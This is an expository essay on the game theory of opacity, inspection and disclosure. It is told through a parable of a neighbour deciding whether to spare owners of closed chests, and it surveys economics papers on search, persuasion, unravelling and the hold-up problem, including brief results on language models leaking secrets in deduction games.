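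A mediator could help the owners too. Suppose half of them are rich, and a mediator everyone trusts looks into the chests and sets a tribute of 50 for the rich and 20 for the poor. The neighbour collects 3,500 instead of 3,250, the rich keep 10 each, and the poor live. But the neighbour could tell from the bills for 50 which owners are rich, and then ask them for the other 10.

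## When costly inspection protects and when it condemns

A mediator whom everyone trusts is hard to find, so the neighbour may have to open the chests herself. Suppose each chest has an iron lid, and she must pay a locksmith c to force it open before she can see inside. As before, a valuable chest is worth 100 to her if its owner lives, and his ground is worth 15. A high price for opening the lid discourages her from looking, which protects some owners and condemns others, depending on what she would do without looking.

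### What a look is worth

Without looking in the chest, she can still spare the owner, for an average of pV, or burn his house, for D. She can now also look first, at cost c, and spare him if the chest is valuable or burn the house if it is empty, for an average of pV + (1 − p)D − c.

If pV is at least D, she would spare him if she didn't look. Looking changes her decision only if the chest is empty, in which case she gains the ground, so she looks only if c is below (1 − p)D. If pV is less than D, she would burn the house if she didn't look. She then looks only if c is below p(V − D), which is also what learning was worth to her when she could wait a year.

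| | p = 0.3 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Her best choice without looking | Spare him (30) | Burn the house (15) |
| Look first, then decide | 40.5 − c | 23.5 − c |
| She looks if c is below | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| His chance of survival if she looks | 30% | 10% |
| His chance of survival if she doesn't | 100% | 0% |

At p = 0.3, the owner is safe if the locksmith charges 11 but has only a 30% chance of being safe if the charge is 10. At p = 0.1, he has a 10% chance if the charge is 8 and none if it is 9. When opening the lid is too expensive, the neighbour keeps the opinion she already had. Assets that are hard to inspect therefore help a party only if she already presumes it to be valuable, and only while locksmiths stay expensive.

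A look is worth most to her, 12.75, at p = 0.15, where she is indifferent between sparing him and burning the house. If the locksmith charges more than that, she never looks, whatever p is. A heavier lid is therefore a gamble for an owner who doesn't know his p. If it raises the locksmith's fee from 5 to 12, he is certain to survive at p = 0.3 and certain to die at p = 0.1.

A higher inspection charge also benefits the wrong people. If thirty of a hundred owners have valuable chests, raising the charge from 10 to 11 saves the seventy owners of empty chests. If only ten have valuable chests, raising it from 8 to 9 kills those ten. An owner who knows that his chest is valuable never gains from a higher charge, provided that the neighbour judges correctly once the chest is open.

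Suppose the inspector mistakes one valuable chest in five for an empty one, but never mistakes an empty chest for a valuable one. At p = 0.3, a look is then worth only 5.4 to her. If looking costs 5, she looks, and of every hundred owners, the seventy with empty chests burn along with six of the thirty with valuable ones. If it costs 6, she doesn't look and everyone lives. The owner of a valuable chest therefore has good reason to want inspection to be costly when the inspector is prone to this mistake.

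Perez-Richet and Prady (2012), in *Complicating to Persuade?*, reach a similar conclusion about complex reports. In their model, a sender knows whether a product is good and chooses how complex to make the report on it. A certifier then decides how carefully to read the report, and may still misjudge the product. Senders with bad products copy the complexity of the good ones, since any other level would give them away, so the model lets the good senders set the level. If the certifier leans towards rejection, complexity reduces understanding and makes the certifier demand stronger evidence, so good senders simplify. If the certifier leans towards approval, complexity still reduces understanding but makes the certifier less demanding. If the limit on how well anyone could understand the report is low enough, the second effect is larger and reports become needlessly complex.

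Perez-Richet and Prady had financial products in mind, and they quote George Soros's complaint that rating agencies relied on information from the firms that had created those products. In their model, unlike the basic one, valuable parties have a motive for opacity, but still only if the judge is already inclined to favor them.

### Pandora's boxes

Economists have studied the neighbour's problem as a search through closed boxes. In Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), Pandora faces several boxes, each with an unknown reward and a fee for opening it. She may keep only one reward, and only from a box she has opened. Each box has a "reservation price", the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between accepting it and paying to open the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop once she has found a reward above the reservation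 price of every box still closed.

A box that holds V with probability p and nothing otherwise has a reservation price of V − c/p. At p = 0.1 and c = 8, the chest's reservation price is 20. This is more than the sure 15 the neighbour has from the ground, so she opens the chest. At c = 9 the reservation price falls to 10, and she burns the house instead. The reservation price equals 15 at c = 8.5, which matches the limit in the table.

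Weitzman's rule doesn't cover the case in which she spares an owner without looking. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) allows the searcher to take a box unopened. In one example, a student has a place at a school and can pay to visit it before deciding. The school is worth 1, 2 or 5 to him, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%, and a visit costs 0.25. He enrols without visiting if his alternative is worth 2 or less, rejects the school without visiting if it is worth 4 or more, and visits only if it is worth something in between.

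Doval calls the lower limit the "backup value", which for the chest is c/(1 − p). At p = 0.3 and c = 11, it is 15.7. This is more than the ground is worth, so the neighbour spares the owner and takes the chest unopened. At c = 10, the backup value falls to 14.3, which is less than the ground is worth, so she calls the locksmith.

Doval also shows that, among boxes with the same average reward and inspection cost, those with a wider spread of rewards are better to open and worse to take unopened. This matters to an owner who can influence his reputation. If his neighbour already favours sparing him, he should want to be known for steady, moderate worth. Suppose a look costs her 8. A chest with a 30% chance of holding 100 and one with a 60% chance of holding 50 both average 30, but a look is worth 10.5 to her in the first case and only 6 in the second, so she looks into the first chest and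 spares the second owner unseen. If she means to burn his house, he should instead want to be known for a small chance of great worth. She will look into a chest with a 10% chance of holding 100, but if the chest has a 20% chance of holding 50, a look is worth only 7 and she burns the house without looking.

Long shots attract even more attention when the neighbour has room for only one owner. In Weitzman's main example, a firm may research two technologies but will use only one. The first, alpha, would save it 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second, omega, has a 20% chance of saving 240 and otherwise saves nothing. Alpha is cheaper and quicker to research and has the higher average saving, but the firm should still start with omega, because a success there would end the search. Starting with omega is worth 56.3 on average, slightly more than the 55.9 from starting with alpha.

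If the neighbour is free to spare every owner, she can treat each one separately. If they compete for one place and she can choose an unopened chest, no simple ranking determines where she should start, and Doval shows that the best order may depend on what she finds in the first chest. She can still do well without solving the whole problem. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a searcher who decides in advance which boxes she must open before she can take them is sure of 80% of the best possible result.

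### Agreeing beforehand when to look

So far the neighbour has decided on the spot whether to call the locksmith. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) asks what two parties would agree to before either knows how much one of them will have. Only that party will see the amount, unless somebody pays for an audit. Without an audit, the payment can't depend on the amount, because the party who knows it would report whichever figure led to the smallest payment. Townsend shows that the best agreement sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the amount is low. This resembles an ordinary loan, in which the lender receives a fixed sum and examines the borrower's affairs only after a default.

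Such an agreement could save the poor owners who died in the tribute example. In that example, fifty owners held 60 and fifty held 20, and the neighbour collected 3,250 by demanding 60 from everyone. Suppose she announces instead that anyone who pleads poverty may have his chest opened, at a cost of 8 out of its contents, and that she will take whatever is left. Rich owners gain nothing by pleading poverty, so they pay 60. She gets 12 from each poor owner, collects 3,600, and burns nobody. She collects more than before as long as each inspection costs less than 15.

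The neighbour's own incentives could ruin the arrangement. If only poor owners plead poverty, she already knows what an inspection would find, so she would rather take the 20 and save the locksmith's fee. But once she stopped inspecting, rich owners would plead poverty too. Townsend's parties avoid this by settling the rules in advance and keeping to them, but nothing binds the neighbour to keep inspecting.

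Townsend also found that random audits can be better for both sides. The neighbour could open one chest in ten among those who plead poverty and burn the house of anyone who has lied. Few men would accept a one-in-ten chance of death to save 40. If nobody lied, she would collect 3,960, and nine in ten poor owners would avoid inspection. So a high inspection cost gives less protection than it seems to if the stronger party can punish concealment, because she doesn't need to inspect often.

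### Showing part of the truth

An owner can also influence what his neighbour learns by choosing the evidence she sees. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain how this can work even when she knows he is choosing it for his own benefit. In their example, a judge believes a defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty and will convict only if she thinks the chance is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. With no investigation the judge always acquits, and with a perfect one she convicts 30% of the time.

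But the prosecutor can design an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50% chance of guilt. The prosecutor chose this design because 50% is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of the time, even though she reasons correctly and her beliefs are correct on average.

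The owners could do the same. Suppose 30 of 300 owners have valuable chests (p = 0.1) and nobody can force a lid open. The neighbour then burns all the owners. Suppose their guild now appoints an assayer, who looks into every chest and stamps all 30 valuable ones, plus 170 of the 270 empty ones chosen at random. A stamped chest has a 30/200 chance of being valuable, exactly 0.15, which is enough for the neighbour to spare its owner. Survival rises from zero to two thirds. If the assayer had stamped only the valuable chests, survival would have risen to only 10%.

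No arrangement can do better than this. Kamenica and Gentzkow show it with a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. Here, the owners' chance of survival is zero when the neighbour's belief p is below 0.15, and one otherwise. Evidence can change the neighbour's belief about each chest, but the average must stay at 0.1. The best evidence moves p to zero for some chests and to 0.15 for the rest. A straight line between those two points on the graph has a height of two thirds at p = 0.1, which is the owners' best possible chance of survival.

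The assayer has less freedom if the neighbour can pay a locksmith 8 to look inside a chest. Since 85% of the 200 stamped chests are empty, each look is worth 12.75 to her, so she has them opened and finds the 170 empty ones. To keep her from looking, the assayer must make the stamp more reliable. If only 34 empty chests carry it, a look is worth slightly less than 8, and she spares all 64 stamped owners without looking. About 21% of the 300 owners then survive, compared with 10% if she had inspected. She also gains because she no longer pays the locksmith, and her average payoff per owner rises from 15.5 to 21.8.

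| Cost of a look at p = 0.1 | Survival without an assayer | Survival with the best assayer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 14% |
| 8 | 10% | 21% |
| 9 | 0% | 25% |
| 12 | 0% | 50% |
| 12.75 or more | 0% | 67% |

Making inspection more expensive condemns these owners when there is no assayer, but when there is one, each increase up to 12.75 helps them. A party that the stronger one presumes to be worthless can therefore benefit from being hard to inspect, but only if it can also supply credible partial evidence.

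This agrees with a general result by Matysková and Montes (2023). As Lukyanov and Safaryan (2025) describe it in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification*, a sender who can disclose information for free has an optimal policy that leaves the receiver no reason to investigate further, and the sender never loses when investigation becomes more expensive. Lukyanov and Safaryan find that this can change if disclosure costs the sender something. The sender may then disclose less when verification becomes cheaper, let the receivers discover good news for themselves, and end up better off. In a simple case from the table, owners who can't afford an assayer are better off when a look costs 8 than when it costs 9.

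The scheme requires commitment. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or conceal the result once it is known. Their prosecutor chooses the tests, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. Likewise, the owners would need an assayer they couldn't bribe, and each would have to accept the test before knowing whether he would get a stamp. An owner with an empty, unstamped chest would give anything he had for a stamp. If the assayer sold even one extra stamp, the chance that a stamped chest was valuable would fall to 30/201, which is below 0.15, and all 201 stamped owners would burn.

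The same would happen if the ground turned out to be worth 16 to the neighbour. A cautious guild would leave a margin, perhaps by stamping only 120 empty chests. The chance that a stamped chest is valuable would then rise to 20%, and survival would fall to half. The scheme mainly benefits owners of empty chests, or people who must choose a policy before they know what they have.

### Does irreversibility favour opacity?

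Kirk makes the stronger claim that when failure is permanent, a system may need opacity to survive. In Kirk's model, several players act repeatedly without seeing the system's true state. They observe signals from a common channel and end up with essentially the same beliefs. If the system fails, as when a state defaults or a regime falls, it never recovers, and everyone gets nothing from then on. Before play begins, the players choose how much noise to add to the channel, and nobody can secretly buy a clearer signal.

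The danger comes from a threshold in the players' beliefs. Somebody acts in a way that may bring the system down when beliefs are on the pessimistic side of it, but not otherwise. Kirk calls an outcome "limit-viable" if the chance of collapse by any given date approaches zero as the underlying noise does. Kirk states three main results for systems with such a threshold. Maximum transparency gives the lowest chance of survival, so any limit-viable equilibrium needs some opacity. Some games have no limit-viable equilibrium under maximum transparency but have one under enough noise. In those games, players who can choose the level of noise in advance will choose some noise.

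The chest example has the main ingredients of Kirk's argument, since fire is permanent and the neighbour switches from burning to sparing at p = 0.15. The argument depends on survival being "locally concave" in beliefs around the threshold, meaning that its graph bends downwards there and spreading beliefs out lowers average survival. If survival had this shape, any further information near the threshold would hurt the owner.

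Information does hurt him just above the threshold. At p = 0.16 he is safe, but news that will move her to 0.14 or 0.18 with equal probability gives him an even chance of dying. Just below the threshold, information helps him. At p = 0.14 he is certain to die, and news that will move her to 0.12 or 0.16 with equal probability gives him an even chance of living. His chance of survival is a step function of p, which isn't concave around the jump, so permanent failure doesn't by itself make information harmful.

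Kirk's proof goes wrong here. It replaces the jump with a bend where survival starts to rise more steeply. Kirk calls this bend concave, but a graph that gets steeper as it rises is convex, and on a convex graph more information improves the average outcome. Kirk also writes that the effect has no counterpart in persuasion problems without permanent failure, but the same kind of step appears in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a judge who decides a single case.

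The paper's examples don't support the general claim. In one example, two players each decide whether to continue or withdraw, and a single withdrawal destroys the system. If both continue, they get a positive payoff in one state and zero in the other, while collapse always gives them zero. Neither player can gain by withdrawing, so both continuing forever is an equilibrium, however clear their signals are.

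In the other example, a colonial power sets taxes and chooses how accurately to measure the colony's stability. Kirk argues that it should prefer noisy measurements, because precise ones may lead it to tax too heavily and cause a revolt. But the colonial power is a single decision-maker, so by Good's theorem a free measurement can't lower its average payoff. Noise might make a revolt less likely, but the power would lose more revenue than the added safety is worth to it.

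A weaker version of Kirk's thesis is still true. When twenty of a hundred chests are valuable, opacity is necessary because every owner survives only if the lids stay shut. But the neighbour must start above the threshold and be unable to look for herself. At p = 0.3 and c = 8, shutting the lids doesn't help the owners, because she pays to open them. The assayer would raise survival from 30% to 64% by giving her more information.

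Research on banks also finds that whether opacity protects them depends on how strong they are. In *Transparency in the Financial System* (2012), Bouvard, Chaigneau and de Motta study investors who know the average quality of banks but can't tell which ones are sound. A regulator can tell, and can publish what it knows. When the average is high, investors leave their money in every bank if the regulator stays silent, but run on the weak ones if it publishes. When the average is low, they run on every bank unless the regulator publishes, which saves the strong ones. In *Disclosures, Rollover Risk, and Debt Runs* (2019), Carré models debts and beliefs that change over time, and finds that opacity makes runs less likely if and only if the banks' underlying position is strong.

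Bouvard and his co-authors relate their result to the 2010 argument over whether to publish the results of Europe's bank stress tests. Spain wanted to publish them because it thought investors were too gloomy about its banks. Germany, whose economy was in better condition, was reluctant. Both positions match the model's recommendations, though two cases are weak evidence.

The regulator's policy has a flaw if the regulator knows the banks' average quality and investors don't. If it publishes only when banks are weak on average, publishing is itself bad news, so it will be tempted to keep quiet early in a crisis. Bouvard and colleagues suggest that it may have to commit to a fixed level of transparency, even though less transparency then means rarer but larger runs. The owner of the chest has a similar problem, because his neighbour can draw conclusions from his decision to keep the lid shut.

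## What the stronger party infers from silence

Most neighbours would conclude that the chest is empty. If its owner had something a neighbour wanted, he would surely show her, so she takes the shut lid as evidence that he has nothing. The objection is serious because she can infer this without hiring a locksmith or waiting for the harvest.

### How silence unravels

Suppose each owner has a chest that is equally likely to be worth 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 to the neighbour. He knows what is in it and can open the lid for free. The more she thinks an owner is worth to her, the more of his field she lets him keep.

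Suppose five chests are worth 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. If they all stay shut, the stronger party values each at the average, which is 20. The owner of the chest worth 40 does better by opening it. The chests still shut then average 15, so the owner of the one worth 30 opens it too, and the average falls to 10. The owner of the one worth 20 opens next, which leaves an average of 5, and then the owner of the one worth 10. Only the empty chest is still shut, so the stronger party knows that it is empty. Economists call this process unravelling.

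*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this inference with a seller of boxed apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller can withhold the number but can't lie about it. Buyers assume an unlabelled box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have written "at least three" on it. If he writes "at least six", they conclude that there are exactly six. This is because if a better and a worse seller made the same statement, buyers would pay a price between the values of their products, and the better seller would gain by proving what he had. Buyers can work this out without any experience of the seller, so the neighbour could reach the same conclusion about the first owner she ever met.

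Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman then reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. So an owner with a hundred papers, whose neighbour will read only five, can keep 95 private without the neighbour thinking they are worthless.

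Both proofs assume that the owner knows what his chest is worth and can prove it for free, and that the neighbour knows he can. They also assume that she responds to small differences in value.

### When she can only keep or destroy

In the basic model, the stronger party doesn't respond to small differences in an owner's value, because she can only spare him or burn him out. If his land is worth 15 to her, an owner she values at 20 is as safe as one she values at 40. When no owner reveals his value, she spares them all because their average value of 20 exceeds 15, so an owner worth 40 gains nothing by revealing his.

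Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, make the same point about a customer who can only buy or not buy. The seller of a good product may not mind if the customer confuses it with some worse ones, so long as she buys. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) adds the example of a policymaker who must choose among a few alternatives, so slightly better news may not change the decision.

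But there is a second equilibrium, in which the neighbour takes a shut lid as a sign of low value. The owners of chests worth 20, 30 and 40 then open them to save themselves. The chests that stay shut are worth 5 on average, so she is right to burn them. Both equilibria pass a general test given by Titova and Zhang. Every owner must do at least as well as he would by revealing everything, and the neighbour's response to each statement must be her best one, given which owners make it.

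| | All lids shut | Every owner worth more than his ground opens |
|---|---|---|
| Ground worth 15 | Shut chests average 20, and all five types live | Shut chests average 5, and only 20, 30 and 40 live |
| Ground worth 25 | Shut chests average 20, and all five types burn | Shut chests average 10, and only 30 and 40 live |

If the ground is worth 25, silence does not protect the owners. Those with a 30 or a 40 will open their chests to avoid being burned, and the others cannot save themselves if a chest can only be open or shut. If an owner could instead prove just that his chest holds at least 10, perhaps by letting her weigh it, four of the five types could do so. Their chests average exactly 25, so she would spare all four.

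When the ground is worth 15, theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium the owners will reach, but the silent one looks fragile. The neighbour prefers the other, which brings her an average of 24 per plot instead of 20. She could try to bring it about by threatening to burn every shut chest. She would be bluffing, since carrying out the threat would lose her 5 a plot if nobody opened. But the owner of a good chest has no reason to test her, because opening it keeps him safe whatever the others do, while keeping it shut is safe only if enough others do the same. If only the owners of 40s open, the remaining chests average 15, just enough to survive. If the owners of 30s open as well, the average drops to 10 and she burns the rest. She could probably get the first owners to open by promising a sack of grain to anyone who shows her a chest worth keeping.

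Only the owners of a 0 and a 10 benefit from silence, and they depend on their neighbours staying silent too, although the neighbours gain nothing from doing so.

### Owners who can't prove what they have

Many parties could not reveal what they are worth even if they wanted to. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. In Dye's model, investors aren't sure that the manager has any information to release, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. Milgrom had assumed that the buyer can detect any concealment, and had suggested the case where the buyer can't as a subject for later work.

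Suppose half of 100 owners cannot prove what they have, however much it is, because their locks have rusted or they own papers they can't read. Their 50 chests are worth 20 on average. Of the 50 owners who can open their chests, the 30 with at least 20 do so. The other 20, whose chests are worth 5 on average, keep them shut. The 70 shut chests are then worth an average of (50 × 20 + 20 × 5)/70, or about 15.7.

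If her treatment of owners is graded, unravelling stops here, because an owner with a 10 would rather have her think he has 15.7. If she can only keep or destroy, and the ground is worth 15, she spares all 70 silent owners, even though everyone who could save himself by opening has already done so. There is therefore no longer an equilibrium in which she punishes silence. Owners hiding a low value are safe because so many of the other silent owners are unable to show what they have.

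This protection works only if at least four in nine owners can't prove what their chests are worth. If only 40 in 100 can't, and all the others with good chests open them, the shut chests average 14.4, so she burns all 64, including 24 that were worth keeping. If the ground is worth 25, the reply saves nobody, because even the owners who can't prove anything average only 20, and being unable to prove one's worth is only a disadvantage. The result extends beyond rusted locks. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) notes that unravelling fails in several models in which some types have no message that sets them apart from all the others.

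An owner who seemed unable to open his chest may later reveal that he could. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, consider investors who learn bad news about a firm from another source. If the managers then disclose information showing that things are not as bad as feared, investors can tell that the managers had it all along. Similarly, an owner whose chest is worth 10 will keep it shut while the stronger party values shut chests at 15.7. If she hears that damp has ruined most of the chests in the district and now values shut ones at 8, he will open his, and she will know that its lock was never rusted.

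### When showing has a price

The other standard reply is that disclosure may be expensive. Grossman's example is a doctor who could explain a contribution to ulcer research only by giving the patient something like four years of medical school. Robert Verrecchia built a model around such costs in 1983. Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)* that, because disclosure is costly, a manager with discretion discloses only information above some threshold of quality.

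Under graded treatment, suppose that an owner has to ruin a lock worth 12 to open his chest. If every owner starts out silent, the owner of a 40 opens, since that leaves him with 28 and silence would get him 20. The owner of a 30 opens next, since 18 is better than 15. But the owner of a 20 would be left with 8, and she values the shut chests at 10, so he stays silent and the process stops. If the lock were worth only 6, he would open and be left with 14, and only the owners of a 0 and a 10 would stay silent.

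Zhu notes that the disclosure threshold falls as the cost of disclosure does, and that this cost may decline over time, which might help explain why firms delay reporting their accounts. If the cost does decline, the neighbour should infer more from a lid that is still shut after ten years than from one that has been shut for a week, because the owner may no longer have a good excuse for silence.

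Having to ruin the lock to open a chest has a different effect when she can only keep or destroy. A man will ruin a lock to save his life, so the equilibrium in which she burns every shut chest survives. But the loss of the lock also makes the equilibrium in which everyone keeps their chests shut more stable. When opening was free, the owner of a 40 had nothing to lose by showing his chest, but now he would waste a good lock if she was going to spare him anyway. He would lose much more if she took what she saw.

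### How sceptical people really are

Unravelling also assumes that the neighbour follows the reasoning to the end, and experiments suggest that many people don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple game in which a sender chooses whether to reveal private information to a receiver, who then acts on what he or she believes. Both sides also stated their beliefs. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, instead of revealing everything as the theory predicts. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they thought receivers would do, and on average they were right. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence, at least when they didn't get repeated feedback.

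This is good evidence that people can profit from hiding bad news. An owner whose life is at stake can take less comfort from it, because the neighbour would have to make a large error. When the owners of the three best types open, the shut chests are worth 5. Suppose the neighbour's estimate lies between 5 and 20, the naive figure she would reach by ignoring that others have opened. With the ground worth 15, she spares the shut chests only if her estimate is at least two thirds of the way from 5 to 20. If the ground were worth 8, a fifth of the way would be enough.

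Experience is also likely to work against him, because it tends to correct her when she is too lenient but not when she is too harsh. If she spares the silent owners, she will find out over the years how little they had and become harder on the next ones. If she burns them, the contents burn too, and she never learns that she was too suspicious.

The subjects were also dealing with people of roughly their own ability. A party that is strong because it reasons well is less likely to stop partway through the argument.

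### Cheap boxes

So far we have assumed a fixed number of owners, but silence also attracts imitators. In the running example, a chest is worth either 100 or nothing, and the ground is worth 15. Suppose the real owners can't open their chests, and anybody can build a sealed box and put it in front of his house.

The neighbour spares everyone as long as at least 15% of the chests are real, or about 5.7 fakes for each real one. If there are 20 real chests, she will tolerate 113 fakes. The 114th brings the share just below 15%, and she burns everyone, including the man who made it. The impostors have no reason to hold back for each other's sake, and they may not be able to count one another.

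Grossman compares the situation of sellers who can't distinguish themselves with George Akerlof's "lemons" problem in used cars. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones and offer less than a good car is worth, the owners of good cars keep them. The owner of the chest can't withdraw from the market like this, because his neighbour will decide what to do about the house whether or not the owner likes the terms.

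Suppose a fake box costs 1, and each impostor values his life at 50 and will certainly lose it without a box. He will make a fake if it gives him more than a one-in-fifty chance of survival. If there are enough such people, fakes will multiply until only 15% of the boxes are real, at which point the neighbour is indifferent between sparing and burning. Here we have to drop the convention that she spares owners when she is indifferent, because in equilibrium she spares only one box owner in fifty. If she spared more, people would make more fakes, and if she spared fewer, they would stop making them. The real owners therefore have a 2% chance of survival. If a fake cost 10, they would have a 20% chance.

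A sealed box therefore protects its owner only to the extent that it is hard to copy. The neighbour gains nothing from the chests either, because her average payoff is 15 per plot, the same as if no valuable chests existed.

### A signal that impostors can't send

The real owners need some act that the impostors won't imitate. In Michael Spence's 1973 model, which Milgrom cites as an example of signalling, that act is getting an education. Talented workers get more of it than others do, so employers can tell them apart by their degrees. The signal works because education is a greater burden for untalented workers, and the higher wage isn't worth it to them.

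A signal that separates real owners from impostors is much harder to find when the prize is survival. Suppose a real owner can put on an impressive display for 10, while an impostor would have to spend 40. That gap might be enough in a labour market, but an impostor who values his life at 50 will spend the 40 to save it. The display separates the two only if the impostor would have to spend more than his life is worth to him, or more than he has.

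Grossman suggests warranties for cases in which a seller can't prove quality. It may be hard to show that a car is well built, but anybody can see when it breaks down, so the seller can promise to cover the buyer's full loss if it does. Grossman finds that sellers of both good and bad products will offer this full warranty, because buyers would take anything less as a sign of poor quality. Buyers never learn how good the car is, but they don't need to because the warranty covers their loss.

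That would suit the owner well, since he could guarantee his neighbour the 15 she would get from the ground and keep his lid shut for good. But Grossman's buyer can rely on the seller to pay, and the neighbour can't rely on the owner. An impostor who expects to burn today will promise to pay any amount next year, because if he defaults she can do no worse to him than she already planned. She would therefore want the 15 in advance, but if the owner has it on hand, she could take it without his consent.

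His remaining option is to show a sample of his work, which can protect him even if some impostors can fake it. If every real owner can produce a sample, she will spare everyone who has one as long as there are fewer than 5.7 successful fakes for each real box. That limit is 56 of the 90 impostors if ten boxes in a hundred are real, and five of the 99 if only one is.

The better a sample is as proof, the more it is likely to reveal. Players of the party game Chameleon face this problem. All but one of them know a secret, and they have to identify the one who doesn't, the chameleon, without giving the secret away. Their remarks have to be precise enough to show that they know the secret, but not so precise that the chameleon can work it out.

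*Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) had language models play The Chameleon, including versions of GPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. The models that knew the secret identified the chameleon but failed to keep the secret from it. They won far less often than even trivial strategies would have. *SocialGym* (2026) found cruder leaks. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o said the secret word outright during discussion in 68% and 96%, respectively, of the games in which they knew it. In Spyfall, where the secret is a location, six of the leakier models, most of them small, were the first to name it in 11% to 78% of games.

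These figures reflect the models' discretion more than the limits of what is possible. A player who blurts out the word has not been forced to choose between proof and secrecy, and trivial strategies succeeded, which shows that the models could have given away less and won more. Many of the models are also well behind the current frontier. But the players had an advantage that the owner lacks, because they were trying to convince one another while keeping the secret from somebody else. The owner has to convince the same person he is hiding it from.

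## Whether value survives disclosure

Even if the owner convinces his neighbour, she may take what he has and burn the house afterwards. The model has excluded this case so far because V is defined as something she gains only while he lives, but she could still gain from many valuable things after his death.

### Recipes and skills

Suppose the chest holds a written recipe for a glaze, worth 100 to anyone who can read it. Once she has read it, she has the 100 whether the potter lives or dies, and burning him out brings her another 15. The recipe's value is separable from its holder, like that of a key or a map to buried silver. His skill, the pots he has yet to make and any help he might give with future troubles are inseparable from him.

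A separable treasure doesn't protect the owner if she can get at it. Forcing the lid and then burning the house brings her an average of 100p + 15 − c, so she calls the locksmith whenever c is below 100p, and the owner dies whatever she finds. At p = 0.1 she would pay up to 10 for a look, more than the 8.5 she would pay when she needed him alive, because she no longer has to give up the ground if she finds treasure.

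He could memorise the recipe and destroy the paper. Unless she can read it out of his brain, she then has to keep him alive until he tells her. But she will burn him once he does, so he has no reason to tell her, and the recipe is worth nothing to her if he never does.

Most people are valuable both for what they know and for what they can do. If 60 of the potter's 100 comes from his recipe and 40 from his skill, he can give her the recipe and still be worth more to her than his ground. He could safely give away up to 85. An owner with a valuable secret but no trade may therefore be in more danger than a competent potter with no secrets.

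### Arrow's paradox

Someone who wants to trade a recipe for his life has to sell information, which is hard even when the buyer can't use force. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) explains why. The buyer doesn't know what the information is worth until she has it, and by then she has "in effect acquired it without cost". A single buyer can also copy the information at little cost and resell it, ruining the seller's monopoly. Patents and similar laws help only in part, because using information productively tends to reveal some of it.

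Arrow suggested that a buyer who can't inspect information before buying it might estimate its value from the average value of similar information in the past. The neighbour does much the same when she judges a closed chest by what she knows of owners in general.

Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, disputes the first part of the paradox. A buyer can know in advance whether some information is relevant to her, so her doubts are about whether the seller can obtain it and will pass it on reliably. If the neighbour's sheep are dying, she knows what a cure would be worth without knowing the cure. This is a fair point about p, but once the owner has described the cure, she can still use it without paying him.

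*Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) sums up what economists call the hold-up problem as a deadlock between "I won't tell you until you pay" and "I won't pay until I know." *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models it with one inventor and one investor. The inventor chooses how much of an idea to disclose. The investor can then pay for the idea or use it for free, so the inventor discloses nothing.

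Their example is John Harrison, the English clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. By their account, officials who had seen the device kept changing the conditions for the prize, and Harrison waited forty years for the full reward, which he needed George III's help to get. They also cite research on 1,600 start-ups seeking funds, which found that many partnerships never form because the founder may fear imitation.

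Inventors who keep quiet can still develop the idea alone and earn part of its value. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) finds an equilibrium in which innovators with weak legal rights protect their largest inventions mainly through secrecy. The owner has no such option if his neighbour's p is below 0.15, because she burns him if he keeps quiet.

### A buyer with a rival

An inventor without legal rights can still get paid if two firms want the idea. Anton and Yao (1994) modeled this in *Expropriation and inventions* and later called it their blackmail model. The inventor reveals the whole idea to one firm for free. That firm could use it without paying, but the inventor could also reveal it to the firm's competitor, so the firm pays the inventor not to.

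Suppose a glaze is worth 100 to a pottery that has it alone, and 30 to each of two potteries that both have it. If the first pottery pays nothing, the inventor can sell the recipe to the second for up to 30, and the first loses 70. The first therefore pays about 30 and keeps about 70. Even an inventor with almost no money can threaten to sell to the second pottery. As Anton and Yao (2005) explain in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, the threat is credible even without spite, because the inventor and the second pottery would both profit from a deal whenever the first offered too little.

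The model assumes that the firms compete, that they can write contracts based on their profits, and that neither can silence the inventor. The neighbour, however, can silence the potter. If she burns him after hearing the recipe, she has her monopoly and his ground, for a total of 115, compared with 70 if she pays him. His threat to talk has put him in more danger, because killing him now saves her from losing 70 as well as gaining her the 15.

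The potter might leave a copy of the recipe with a cousin, who will take it across the river to a rival if he dies. Burning him would then bring the neighbour only 30 + 15 = 45, so she would rather pay. But this is a threat of punishment, not opacity, and it works only if the neighbour can't find the cousin and the cousin won't sell the recipe while the potter is alive.

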